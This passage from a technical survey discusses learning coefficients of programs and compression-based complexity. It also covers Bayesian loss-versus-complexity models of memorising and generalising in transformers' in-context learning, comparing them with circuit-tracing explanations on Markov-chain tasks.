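Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study the learning coefficient $\lambda$ of computer programs. They let a machine misread each entry of its program with some small probability, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space where one can calculate $\lambda$. Two programs that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients, so the posterior can favour one of them.

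Error correction can make a longer program simpler overall. Suppose a program uses one entry once, misreads it with probability $\varepsilon$, and fails whenever it does. A second program does the computation three times and takes a majority vote, so it fails only if it misreads the entry at least twice, which has a probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$. In this framework the loss behaves like the square of the failure probability, which gives $\varepsilon^2$ for the first program and $9\varepsilon^4$ for the second. The entry therefore contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$ in the first program and 1/4 in the second. The vote needs extra instructions, which also add to $\lambda$, so the second program is simpler overall only if the vote protects enough entries.

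Murfet and Troiani also analysed a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Only four of the 30 directions in which its program could vary affected the loss to second order, so counting the program's entries would greatly overstate its complexity.

The objection applies to $P(f)$ because $P(f)$ is the total probability of all weight settings that compute $f$. A function may have a high $P(f)$ because a short program computes it or because a longer program computes it robustly, and we cannot tell which from $P(f)$ alone.

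Work from the same research group has since supplied much of the reply. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, start from a code in which a sender first transmits a model and then the data encoded with it. They give a model a code length of

$$\log\frac{\text{Vol}(W)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

where $\text{Vol}(W)$ is the volume of the whole parameter space and $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings that make nearly the same predictions. Models that fill more of the space get shorter codes. They proved that the total message exceeds the ideal length by $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term, which is the negative logarithm of the fraction in Watanabe's formula. The learning coefficient is then a description length after all, provided that the architecture supplies the language. In language models of the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights,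 those with higher estimated learning coefficients were harder to compress. For compression by rounding the weights, the relation was linear over much of training.

A link to Kolmogorov complexity came in September 2026. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider the *Solomonoff distribution* $M$, which gives a string more probability the more short programs print it. For any computable Bayesian model with marginal likelihood $Z_n$, they proved that

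$$M(X^n) \ge c\,Z_n$$

where $X^n$ is the data and the constant $c$ depends on how long a description the model needs, but not on the data. If the model also meets Watanabe's conditions, its learning coefficient therefore appears in an upper bound on the data's code length, $-\log M(X^n)$. The proof constructs a single program that samples from the model by choosing ever smaller regions of its parameter space. Because this is only an upper bound, quite different programs might describe the same data more briefly. The learning coefficient and the shortest description are related, but the theorem doesn't make them equal.

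*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a closer connection, in which ordinary minimisation of the weights' size acts as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper, objects to any appeal to the authority of Kolmogorov complexity, because any runnable predictor corresponds to one of many computable measures of description length.

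The choice of measure affects which functions count as simple. Mingard's thesis describes a network with discrete weights whose functions correspond exactly to logical formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or". Random networks of this kind are exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas. The parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, takes one line in most programming languages. Measured by formula length, it is one of the most complex functions, since for seven inputs its shortest formula has 64 clauses.

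## A Bayesian model of memorising and generalising in transformers

Researchers can also estimate from trained networks how heavily training penalises complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this for small transformers that can solve the same task in two ways, one simpler and the other with a lower training loss. Its statistical model gives each solution a weight that depends on its loss and complexity, and three fitted numbers describe how the weights change across a whole set of training runs.

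### Learning from the context

*In-context learning* is the use of earlier tokens in the input to improve later predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, for example, a language model will usually continue with the French for the fourth. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, measure it by how much the loss falls as the context grows, and argue that ordinary next-token training makes it inevitable. The lowest possible expected loss at any position is the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it. In a stationary process, whose statistics are the same at every position, this entropy never rises as the context grows:

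$$H(X_{\ell+1} \mid X_1,\dots,X_\ell) \le H(X_\ell \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\ell-1})$$

A network close to the minimum at every position therefore predicts later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, on average. The argument covers only sequences from the training distribution. Two networks that reach the minimum on that distribution can still make different predictions on a new kind of sequence.

### Two predictors for the urn task

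In Wurgaft and colleagues' simplest task, there are $D$ urns, where $D$ is the *task diversity*. Each urn holds balls of $m$ types, in proportions drawn uniformly at random. To make a training sequence, a program picks an urn and draws balls from it with replacement. The transformer has to predict each ball from the ones before it, without knowing which urn they came from.

The *memorising predictor* is the ideal Bayesian strategy for a learner who assumes that only the $D$ training urns exist. If $w_{dk}$ is the share of type $k$ in urn $d$, and the sequence $s$ so far contains $n_k$ balls of type $k$, it predicts type $k$ with probability

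$$M(k \mid s) = \frac{\sum_d w_{dk} \prod_{j} w_{dj}^{\,n_j}}{\sum_d \prod_{j} w_{dj}^{\,n_j}}$$

The *generalising predictor* assumes the wider distribution that the urns came from. It needs only the counts:

$$G(k \mid s) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

where $n$ is the number of balls so far. (The paper leaves out the $m$, without which the probabilities add up to more than one.)

Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After three red balls and one blue from the first urn, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.76 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.67. The true probability is 0.80, so memorising works better. If a new urn has produced 60 red balls and 40 blue, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.80, because the sequence is far more likely under the first training urn than the second and the prior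 allows no others. The generalising predictor gives 0.60.

### Regression and classification

The second task is linear regression. Each of the $D$ tasks is a vector $w$ of normally distributed weights, and a sequence consists of random inputs $x_i$ followed by outputs $w^\top x_i$ plus a little noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The memorising predictor averages the $D$ training vectors, giving vector $w_d$ a weight proportional to

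$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_d^\top x_i)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With enough examples in the context, nearly all the weight goes to the training vector that fits them best.

In the classification task, each of the $D$ "tasks" is a random vector with a label of 0 or 1. A sequence contains noisy copies of several labelled vectors, followed by an unlabelled noisy copy of one of them. The generalising predictor copies the label from the most similar vectors in the context. The memorising predictor ignores the context and uses the labels of the most similar training vectors, so it is useless for vectors outside the training data.

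### From generalising to memorising

For each task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained one small transformer at each of 11 diversities, from 4 to 4,096, generally for 100,000 steps. They compared the predictions of each network $h$ with both ideal predictors, using a distance $d$, and calculated

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

This relative distance is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor.

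After a fixed amount of training, networks with few training tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and networks with many behaved like the generalising one. Raventós and colleagues had reported a similar threshold in the number of tasks for regression in 2023. With an intermediate number of tasks, such as 256 urns, a network first approached the generalising predictor and later moved towards the memorising one, so its predictions for new urns improved and then got worse. This is *transient generalisation*, which Singh and colleagues had described in a classification task.

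The memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on training sequences, so the training data alone cannot explain why networks generalise first. In the earlier examples of inductive bias, the solutions fitted the data equally well. Here the bias must initially outweigh the memorising predictor's better fit, and more training must be able to overcome that bias.

### Weighing loss against complexity

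Wurgaft and colleagues predict a network's output with a weighted average of the two ideal predictors:

$$h_{\text{pred}}(s) = \sigma(\eta)\,M(s) + \big(1 - \sigma(\eta)\big)\,G(s), \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the logarithm of the posterior odds of memorising against generalising. Bayes' rule splits it into a part for the training data and a part for the prior:

$$\eta = \log\frac{P(\text{data} \mid M)}{P(\text{data} \mid G)} + \log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

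The loss is a negative log-likelihood, so an ideal Bayesian learner that had seen $N$ sequences would have a data term of $N\,\Delta L(D)$, where $\Delta L(D)$ is the generalising predictor's average loss minus the memorising predictor's. Neural networks learn more slowly than that. The first assumption is that training loss follows a power law, $L(n) \approx L(\infty) + A n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Adding up the second part over $N$ training steps gives

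$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

Wurgaft and colleagues divide this total by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one step to get an effective number of observations, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. This part of the derivation is loose because they treat $\gamma$ as a constant, although the divisor is a predictor's average loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with the diversity.

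The second assumption is a simplicity prior, for which the experiments that count functions provide independent evidence:

$$P(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$$

$K(Q)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of predictor $Q$, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the penalty rises with complexity for a transformer. Putting the two parts together gives

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta$$

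where $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ is shorthand for $\ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)$, a difference between two powers and not a power of a difference. Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. The loss term grows with training and eventually favours memorising.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these complexities by compression. For each predictor, they put together a short Python program and any data it needs, removed comments and extra white space, and compressed what remained with four standard programs. They took the smallest compressed size, in bits, as the estimate. In the urn task, the memorising predictor needs a table of every training urn, so its estimated complexity grows with the diversity. The generalising predictor needs only code for counting, which stays the same size.

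### A worked example

Let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term be 10, so that $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 10$. The last column applies the resulting weights to the new urn that produced 60 red balls and 40 blue:

| Training steps $N$ | $\eta$ | Weight on memorising | Predicted probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 22,500 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.80 |

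Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which the two predictors have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Doubling the complexity term to 20 moves this crossover from 10,000 steps to 40,000. Raising the task diversity also reduces $\Delta L$, because a large enough set of training tasks is hard to distinguish from the wider distribution. If $\Delta L$ halves as well, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps. Generalisation then appears permanent if training stops after 100,000 steps, which is how the model explains the diversity threshold.

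### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' predictions, separately for each of 72 combinations of task, context length, number of dimensions and network width. Each combination gives a map of behaviour by training time and diversity, with 11 training runs and many checkpoints. They fitted the model to 80% of the points on each map. Averaged over the maps, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns. The fitted weights also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the relative distances, which the fit had not used. An earlier method by Park and colleagues, which estimates a separate weight for every point, would need more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

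This is a very good fit for three parameters, but the held-out points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so many are probably close to fitted checkpoints of the same run. The model also cannot describe the start of training. At $N = 0$ it puts most of the weight on generalising, while a real untrained network neither memorises nor generalises. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only once some blend of the two predictors comes close to the network's output, and they chose the cut-off for this by judgement.

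They made another adjustment in three classification conditions with 16-dimensional vectors. In these conditions, the transformers strongly favoured memorising when there were few vectors, but the two programs compressed to about the same size, so the model could not explain this preference. Multiplying the generalising program's size by five fixed most of the problem. Copying a label takes little Python code but may be hard for a transformer to learn. The compressed size also leaves out the library functions that both programs call, and some of these may be much harder than others for a transformer to implement.

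Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$ the penalty on complexity was far too severe, and without $\alpha$ the model switched to memorising much too early.

Wider networks memorised more, and in the model $\beta$ fell roughly exponentially as the feed-forward layers widened. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks may penalise complexity less. That is plausible, but $\beta$ is the exponent of a rough complexity estimate, so it could also reflect other effects of width that the formula leaves out.

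### Predictions about the time to memorise

The model makes three predictions about the course of training. The first is that the relative distance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. The measured curves had this shape, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three further parameters to each run, including the height at which the curve levels off. In theory that height should be 1, but many runs at a constant learning rate levelled off before reaching it. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the theory. In regression, this worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

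The second prediction is that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover. They checked this with derivatives of the fitted S-shaped curves instead of the raw measurements, so this check adds little to the first test.

The third prediction, that the time to reach the crossover grows faster than in proportion to the diversity, is more informative, and it held on the urn task. Training had to be extended to 2 million steps to observe the crossover with 256 urns, and to 10 million steps with 512. Both networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the model predicted.

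It is still unknown whether transformers always memorise eventually. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that above the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues consider this claim refuted, because the relative distance kept rising in regression with 256 and 512 tasks. In those runs, however, the network was still approaching both predictors, though the memorising one faster, so the original observation about absolute distance still held. Under the formula for $N^*$, generalisation can also last indefinitely if $\Delta L$ is close enough to zero. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar division in a simplified system, where the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

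### Runs, sizes and checkpoints instead of seeds

The populations in earlier sections consisted mainly of networks that differed by seed. Each map here has one run per level of diversity, observed at many checkpoints. The runs differ in their training data by design, and the checkpoints of a run are successive states of the same network, so neither the runs nor the checkpoints are exchangeable. The data can show how behaviour changes with diversity and training time, but not how much the results would differ with another seed.

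Wurgaft and colleagues call their model hierarchical because it has Bayesian inference at two levels, over strategies during training and over tasks within a sequence. It has no level for individual networks, since all 11 runs share one $\alpha$, one $\beta$ and one $\gamma$. A version with a middle level might let the learning speed vary by seed:

$$\log \gamma_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \tau^2)$$

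In the worked example, a seed with a $\gamma$ 20% below average would reach the crossover after 15,625 steps instead of 10,000. Running several seeds at each diversity would also show whether all the networks near the crossover blend the two predictors, or whether some have switched and others have not. The smooth paths of individual runs favour blending, but the addition and question-formation experiments showed that a single run can miss much of the variation between seeds.

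Some tasks also need more than two predictors. Park and colleagues identified four for Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. Each predictor either memorises or generalises, and uses either token frequencies or the transitions between tokens. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that the best memorising predictor comes close to its final performance after about 100 tokens, while the corresponding generalising predictor needs about 10,000 tokens to match it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reports that the strategy that replaces in-context learning uses both the weights and the context. Wurgaft and colleagues could add more predictors to the average, but someone would first have to identify them.

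### Generalising as an unfinished form of memorising

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) propose a different explanation of transient generalisation, one that does not involve competition between two strategies. They studied the regression task with kernel regression, whose predictions have the same formula as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. They broke the memorising predictor into polynomial components and calculated the order in which a kernel learns them. As with spectral bias, the kernel learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first.

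In an example with 16 tasks, the kernel first learned the average of the training tasks. With more training sequences, it learned components up to degree three, which together approximate ridge regression. Higher-degree components then moved its predictions towards individual training tasks. On this account, a learner that generalises is underfitting the memorising solution. The theory matched experiments on up to 50,000 training sequences, and the researchers extended the curves to $10^{12}$ by calculation. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they did not fit curves to training runs.

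Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, where the two explanations differ. Removing higher-order statistics from the training tasks, while keeping the number of tasks the same, delayed memorising substantially. They conclude that the timing depends on how closely the tasks resemble a Gaussian distribution, not on how many there are. A table with the same number of task vectors should compress to about the same size, so the model of Wurgaft and colleagues would have to explain the delay through a smaller $\Delta L$. Calculating $\Delta L$ for both sets of tasks would show whether it can explain the delay this way.

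### Weighing grammars in the same way

The trade-off between fit and complexity may also explain why transformers learn tree-based rules. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". The tree-based and linear rules both give "swims" here, but they disagree on test sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims".

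The researchers wrote four probabilistic grammars that can generate the training sentences. A context-free grammar builds phrases out of smaller phrases and follows the tree-based rule. A regular grammar builds sentences from left to right and follows the linear rule. A flat grammar lists every sentence type, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", and a one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other. The prior of a grammar is the probability of all the choices needed to write it down, so grammars with more symbols and rules get less. These are the logarithms for a dataset with 120 sentence types and one with 12:

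| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

The posteriors omit a constant that is the same for every grammar. With 120 types, the context-free grammar has the highest posterior, and transformers trained on such sentences chose the verb form that fits the tree-based rule almost 100% of the time. With 12 types, the one-state grammar, which has no agreement rule, has the highest posterior, and the transformers chose each verb form about half the time.

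The match is encouraging, but it involves only two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation. The winners stayed the same under 49 versions of the prior, but the size of their advantage depended heavily on how well the grammars were written. After an automatic search for more compact grammars, the context-free grammar's lead with 120 types fell from 229 to 67. With 12 types, a context-free grammar now came first, but the search had changed it so much that it no longer enforced the tree-based rule.

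A more important choice is to count each sentence type only once in the likelihood, although the 50,000 training sentences contained each of the 120 types about 400 times. Counting every type $r$ times multiplies the log-likelihoods by $r$. The regular grammar then scores higher than the context-free one from about $r = 11$, and the flat grammar, which memorises, scores highest above about $r = 94$. An ideal learner that treated all 50,000 sentences as separate evidence would therefore memorise, but the transformers followed the tree-based rule. Wurgaft and colleagues' term $N^{1-\alpha}$ discounts repeated evidence partially, while Ahuja and colleagues discount it completely.

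The training objective also affected the outcome. Across five tasks, only language modelling, which predicts every token in the sequence, consistently led to the tree-based rule. Objectives that scored only part of the sequence, such as the verb or the output sentence, often did not. On English question formation, language modelling averaged 76% over five seeds, while the best result from any other objective was 60%, even after changes in depth and width. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network that must predict the whole sentence gains more from a compact description of the sentence's structure. The effect of the objective is another reason to include the training procedure in the definition of a network family.

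### A reference with nothing fitted to the networks

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, removed the option of memorising. Every training sequence came from a source with newly drawn parameters, so there was no fixed list of tasks to learn. They compared transformers with *informed Bayes*, the ideal predictor that knows the family of sources and its prior but not the parameters of the current sequence. For most of the experiments each token stood for a pair of symbols, or the probabilities of the next token shared some structure across contexts. They calculated the reference predictions without fitting anything to the transformers:

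| Quantity, in bits | Informed Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved over 256 coin tosses by learning that the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per token after a random relabelling of the tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss per token after both symbols' transition probabilities change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Saved per token by using the order of earlier tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

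The second and third rows are the most striking, because the transformers made nearly the same errors as the ideal predictor on test sources from outside the training family. For the third row, Feder and Urbanke predicted that changing both symbols would add twice as much error as changing one. Any predictor that handles the two symbols separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling, so this result is weaker evidence that the transformers match the ideal predictor in particular.

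Small networks did not match an informed Bayesian predictor when the structure was hidden. In one experiment, 16 token labels stood for pairs of symbols, and the labels were reassigned to pairs in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token relative to a predictor that knew the source exactly. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs lost 0.124, and one that accounted for them lost 0.038. The two-layer networks therefore performed as if their prior lacked the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost only 0.040, but because depth and training changed together, the comparison cannot show which accounted for the improvement.

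### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The dispute is partly about which prior to use. Raventós and colleagues called the generalising behaviour of their transformers "non-Bayesian" because the best predictor for the training distribution is the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generalising predictor is optimal for the wider distribution, and that a learner with a simplicity prior should adopt it early in training. The two groups mostly agree about what the networks do. The risk in Wurgaft and colleagues' position is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior. Fixing the prior in advance by compression guards against this, but the factor of five in the three classification conditions weakens that protection.

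*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defends the Bayesian view by dividing a network's error into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has, which shrinks as the context grows. The second is the gap between the network and that ideal, whose size still has to be established for each network.

Falck and colleagues proposed a test that needs no particular prior. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor has the *martingale property*: if it imagines the next observation, updates on it and averages over the possible outcomes, it gets its original prediction back. After three red balls and one blue, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 2/3. Another red ball would raise this to 5/7 and a blue one would lower it to 4/7, and

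$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Falck and colleagues found violations of the property in language models and, according to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), concluded that such models are not Bayesian in general. In *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), networks trained on data from a known prior violated the property only slightly for the first few imagined observations and satisfied it after that.

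The weighted average of Wurgaft and colleagues also fails this test, but only narrowly. With the two training urns and equal weights on the two predictors, the average gives red a probability of 0.7157 after three red balls and one blue, but averaging over the imagined next ball gives 0.7165. The two differ because the weights depend only on training and do not change as the sequence unfolds. A fully Bayesian learner would update the weights too. In the worked example, the fixed weights put 99.3% on memorising after 22,500 training steps. But the sequence of 60 red balls and 40 blue is about 8,500 times as probable under the generalising predictor as under the memorising one, so after seeing it, a fully Bayesian learner would put 98% of its weight on generalising. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from training tasks, and they name new tasks as the next step. Testing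 transformers on sequences like the one with 60 red balls and 40 blue would show whether they update the weights.

Comparing average predictions can also fail to distinguish between priors. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give a regression example in which two priors lead to the same average prediction, although one implies a single likely value and the other implies two. They therefore had transformers generate long continuations and calculated the task each one implied, such as the share of each type of ball in an urn. Continuations from an empty prompt give the prior implicit in the transformer's behaviour, and continuations from a given sequence give the posterior. The diversity threshold and transient generalisation both appeared in these recovered distributions for urns, regression and Markov chains, so neither results only from comparing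 average predictions. The method still relies entirely on outputs, and Feder and Urbanke caution that matching an ideal predictor's loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

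## Comparison with inspecting the mechanisms inside networks

Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, so a model fitted to their outputs may not show how the networks produce them. *Mechanistic inspection* explains a network by identifying the internal components and connections that produce its outputs, usually by changing one of them and measuring the effect. Researchers have used both methods to study some of the same questions, including why a transformer memorises or generalises.

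### Three levels of explanation

Marr's levels of analysis help show what each method can explain. The *computational* level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. In Ku and colleagues' example of bird flight, aerodynamics belongs to the computational level, flapping and soaring patterns to the algorithmic level, and muscles, bones and feathers to the implementation level. A language model's problem is to predict the next token, and its parts are artificial neurons and their weighted connections.

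| | Modelling a family's behaviour | Mechanistic inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Outputs of many networks on chosen inputs | Weights and internal activity, usually of one network or a few |
| Yields | A distribution of behaviours, with population parameters | A *circuit*, the set of components and connections behind a behaviour |
| Can predict | What another network from the family will do on similar inputs | What a network will do after someone changes one of its parts |
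| Marr's levels | Mainly computational, sometimes algorithmic | Mainly implementation, sometimes algorithmic |

Both methods can provide evidence at the algorithmic level. One of Ku and colleagues' examples relies entirely on errors in the output. Language models that also process images had to describe several objects in a scene. They sometimes gave one object's colour to another object's shape, and did so more often when the objects had more features in common. This pattern suggests that the models process the objects in parallel, using representations that the objects share.

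Ku and colleagues also note that algorithm and implementation are not clearly separate in neural networks. The same computer program can run on many kinds of chip, but a network's algorithm exists only in its weights.

### Tracing circuits for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy combined the two methods. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ ten-state Markov chains and compared the networks' outputs with Park and colleagues' four ideal strategies. Each strategy either memorises or generalises, using either state frequencies or transitions.

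To see how the generalising strategies differ, suppose state 3 makes up 12 of the 100 states in a sequence so far. The current state is 7, which has occurred nine times before and was followed by state 3 five of those times. The frequency strategy gives state 3 a probability of $(12+1)/(100+10) = 0.12$. The transition strategy gives it $(5+1)/(9+10) = 0.32$.

Every network began by generalising from frequencies. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, while those trained on more switched abruptly to generalising from transitions. Networks somewhat above this threshold eventually memorised their chains too, but the researchers estimate that a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would generalise indefinitely.

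They then looked for the components behind each strategy. A transformer layer has an *attention* block, which gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a *feed-forward* block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. This makes it possible to draw the network as a graph, in this case with 23 connections. *Circuit tracing* then took three steps:

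1. Cut one connection by replacing the vector it carries with the average vector over 512 sequences, and measure how far the network's predictions move.
2. Repeat this for every connection, and keep those with an effect above a fixed threshold.
3. Cut all the other connections at once, check that the predictions survive, and try adding or removing single connections.

The circuit for generalising from transitions is an *induction head*. Its first attention layer copies each state's predecessor into that state's position. The second layer finds positions where the copied predecessor matches the current state and averages the states there, giving a tally of what followed the current state earlier in the sequence.

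The circuit for memorising transitions begins in the same way, but its second attention layer averages codes for all pairs of neighbouring states into a single *task vector*. The last feed-forward block uses this vector and the current state to retrieve the stored transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network then used the first chain's transition probabilities to make its predictions. A model of the outputs alone could not have predicted this result, because it contains no task vector.

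However, the generalising circuits all came from one network, trained on 1,024 chains, and the memorising circuits all came from another, trained on 32. When the researchers applied the transition-memorising circuit to networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, it reproduced those networks' predictions poorly, and adding connections one at a time helped only a little. They suggest that memorising networks above the lower threshold use extra connections, but 64 is below their estimate of that threshold. Swapping task vectors still worked in both networks, so they seem to share the general design even though the specific connections differ.

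### Two explanations of similar observations

Gibson and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both describe transformers that memorise when there are few training tasks, generalise when there are many, and generalise temporarily in between. Their explanations start from different causes:

| Observation | Loss and complexity (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Circuits (Gibson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
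| Few tasks: early memorising | Memorising is fairly simple and fits much better | A memorising circuit develops before the induction head |
| More tasks: generalising, then memorising | Lower loss eventually outweighs greater complexity | The induction head forms first, but memorising eventually reaches a lower loss |
| Very many tasks: lasting generalising | Memorising would take longer than the training run | The network cannot store and retrieve so many chains |

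Wurgaft and colleagues describe their urn task as a simplification of the Markov-chain task, because the order of the balls carries no information. The urn task therefore has no counterpart to an induction head, so the race that sets the lower threshold for Markov chains cannot take place in it. Reddy is an author of both papers.

The two accounts are also mathematically similar. Gibson and colleagues explain the race by imagining that the network averages the predictions of two circuits:

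$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Wurgaft and colleagues average their memorising and generalising predictors in the same way, but they determine the weight from accumulated loss and complexity. In the circuit account, gradient descent adjusts $\vartheta$ towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The weight also affects how the circuits learn, because the gradients for circuits $a$ and $b$ are multiplied by $\vartheta$ and $1-\vartheta$. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, the multiplier for circuit $a$ is nine times as large as that for circuit $b$. A circuit that predicts well early in training can therefore hinder the learning of one that would eventually have predicted better.

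Such a race should make runs with different seeds diverge near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains. Some quickly developed an induction head, while others still had none after 50,000 steps, so this family of networks also falls into separate groups. If transformers on the urn task split in the same way, a smooth weight fitted to one run at each level of diversity would not show the split.

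The upper threshold has a different proposed cause. The time from the start of generalising to the start of memorising grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (7000 - K)^{-2}$$

By this formula, the wait is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, puts the threshold closer to 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolated from four seeds, and no finite training run can prove that a network will never memorise.

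The researchers built a smaller model with only the parts needed for the task vector to find the bottleneck. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states hardly changed the threshold, but removing a hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector lowered it tenfold. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100 numbers. This suggests that the main difficulty is turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities rather than identifying the chain.

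### Interventions that could separate the accounts

Gibson and colleagues tested the race between the circuits by changing how fast each one learns. In one experiment, they slowed the first layer's learning of attention to the previous state by a factor of ten. The induction head needs this attention, but the early memorising circuit does not, because it uses only frequencies. The lower threshold roughly doubled.

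This result is hard to predict from the loss-and-complexity account. The intervention changes neither the training data nor the functions that the network can compute, so the ideal predictors keep the same losses and compressed sizes. The formula therefore predicts no shift if its parameters are fixed in advance. Refitting the parameters could produce a shift by raising $\gamma$, the rate at which evidence accumulates, or lowering $\beta$, the exponent of the complexity penalty. But either change would also make networks memorise sooner when there are few tasks. On the circuit account, slowing the induction head should not speed up memorising in networks that were going to memorise anyway. Comparing memorisation times in networks with and without a slowed induction head, trained on, say, 32 chains, would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations.

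In a second experiment, the researchers told the network which chain had generated each sequence, and the lower threshold rose about tenfold. This fits the circuit account because memorising becomes faster. The other account also predicts a rise, because a memorising predictor that knows the chain has a lower loss from the first token and no longer needs a program to work out which chain it is reading, so only the size of the rise could favour one account over the other.

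The accounts also differ in their predictions for very large numbers of chains. An ideal memorising predictor with unlimited storage should still have a lower loss than the generalising one, so the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues implies that the transformer will memorise if it is trained for long enough. The bottleneck explanation implies that it never will. Training cannot continue indefinitely, so a better test would be to add the same number of weights to either of two feed-forward blocks in the full transformer, the one that encodes pairs or the one that decodes the task vector. A complexity penalty that depends only on the size of the network predicts the same effect for both, while the bottleneck explanation predicts a much larger effect for the decoder.

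Both accounts might be partly right. Complexity could affect how quickly a circuit forms, in which case training would come to favour simpler solutions through the race. Fitting a version of the Bayesian model with all four strategies to the Markov-chain networks, including the slowed ones, would show how much the race adds.

### Predicting rules from attention patterns

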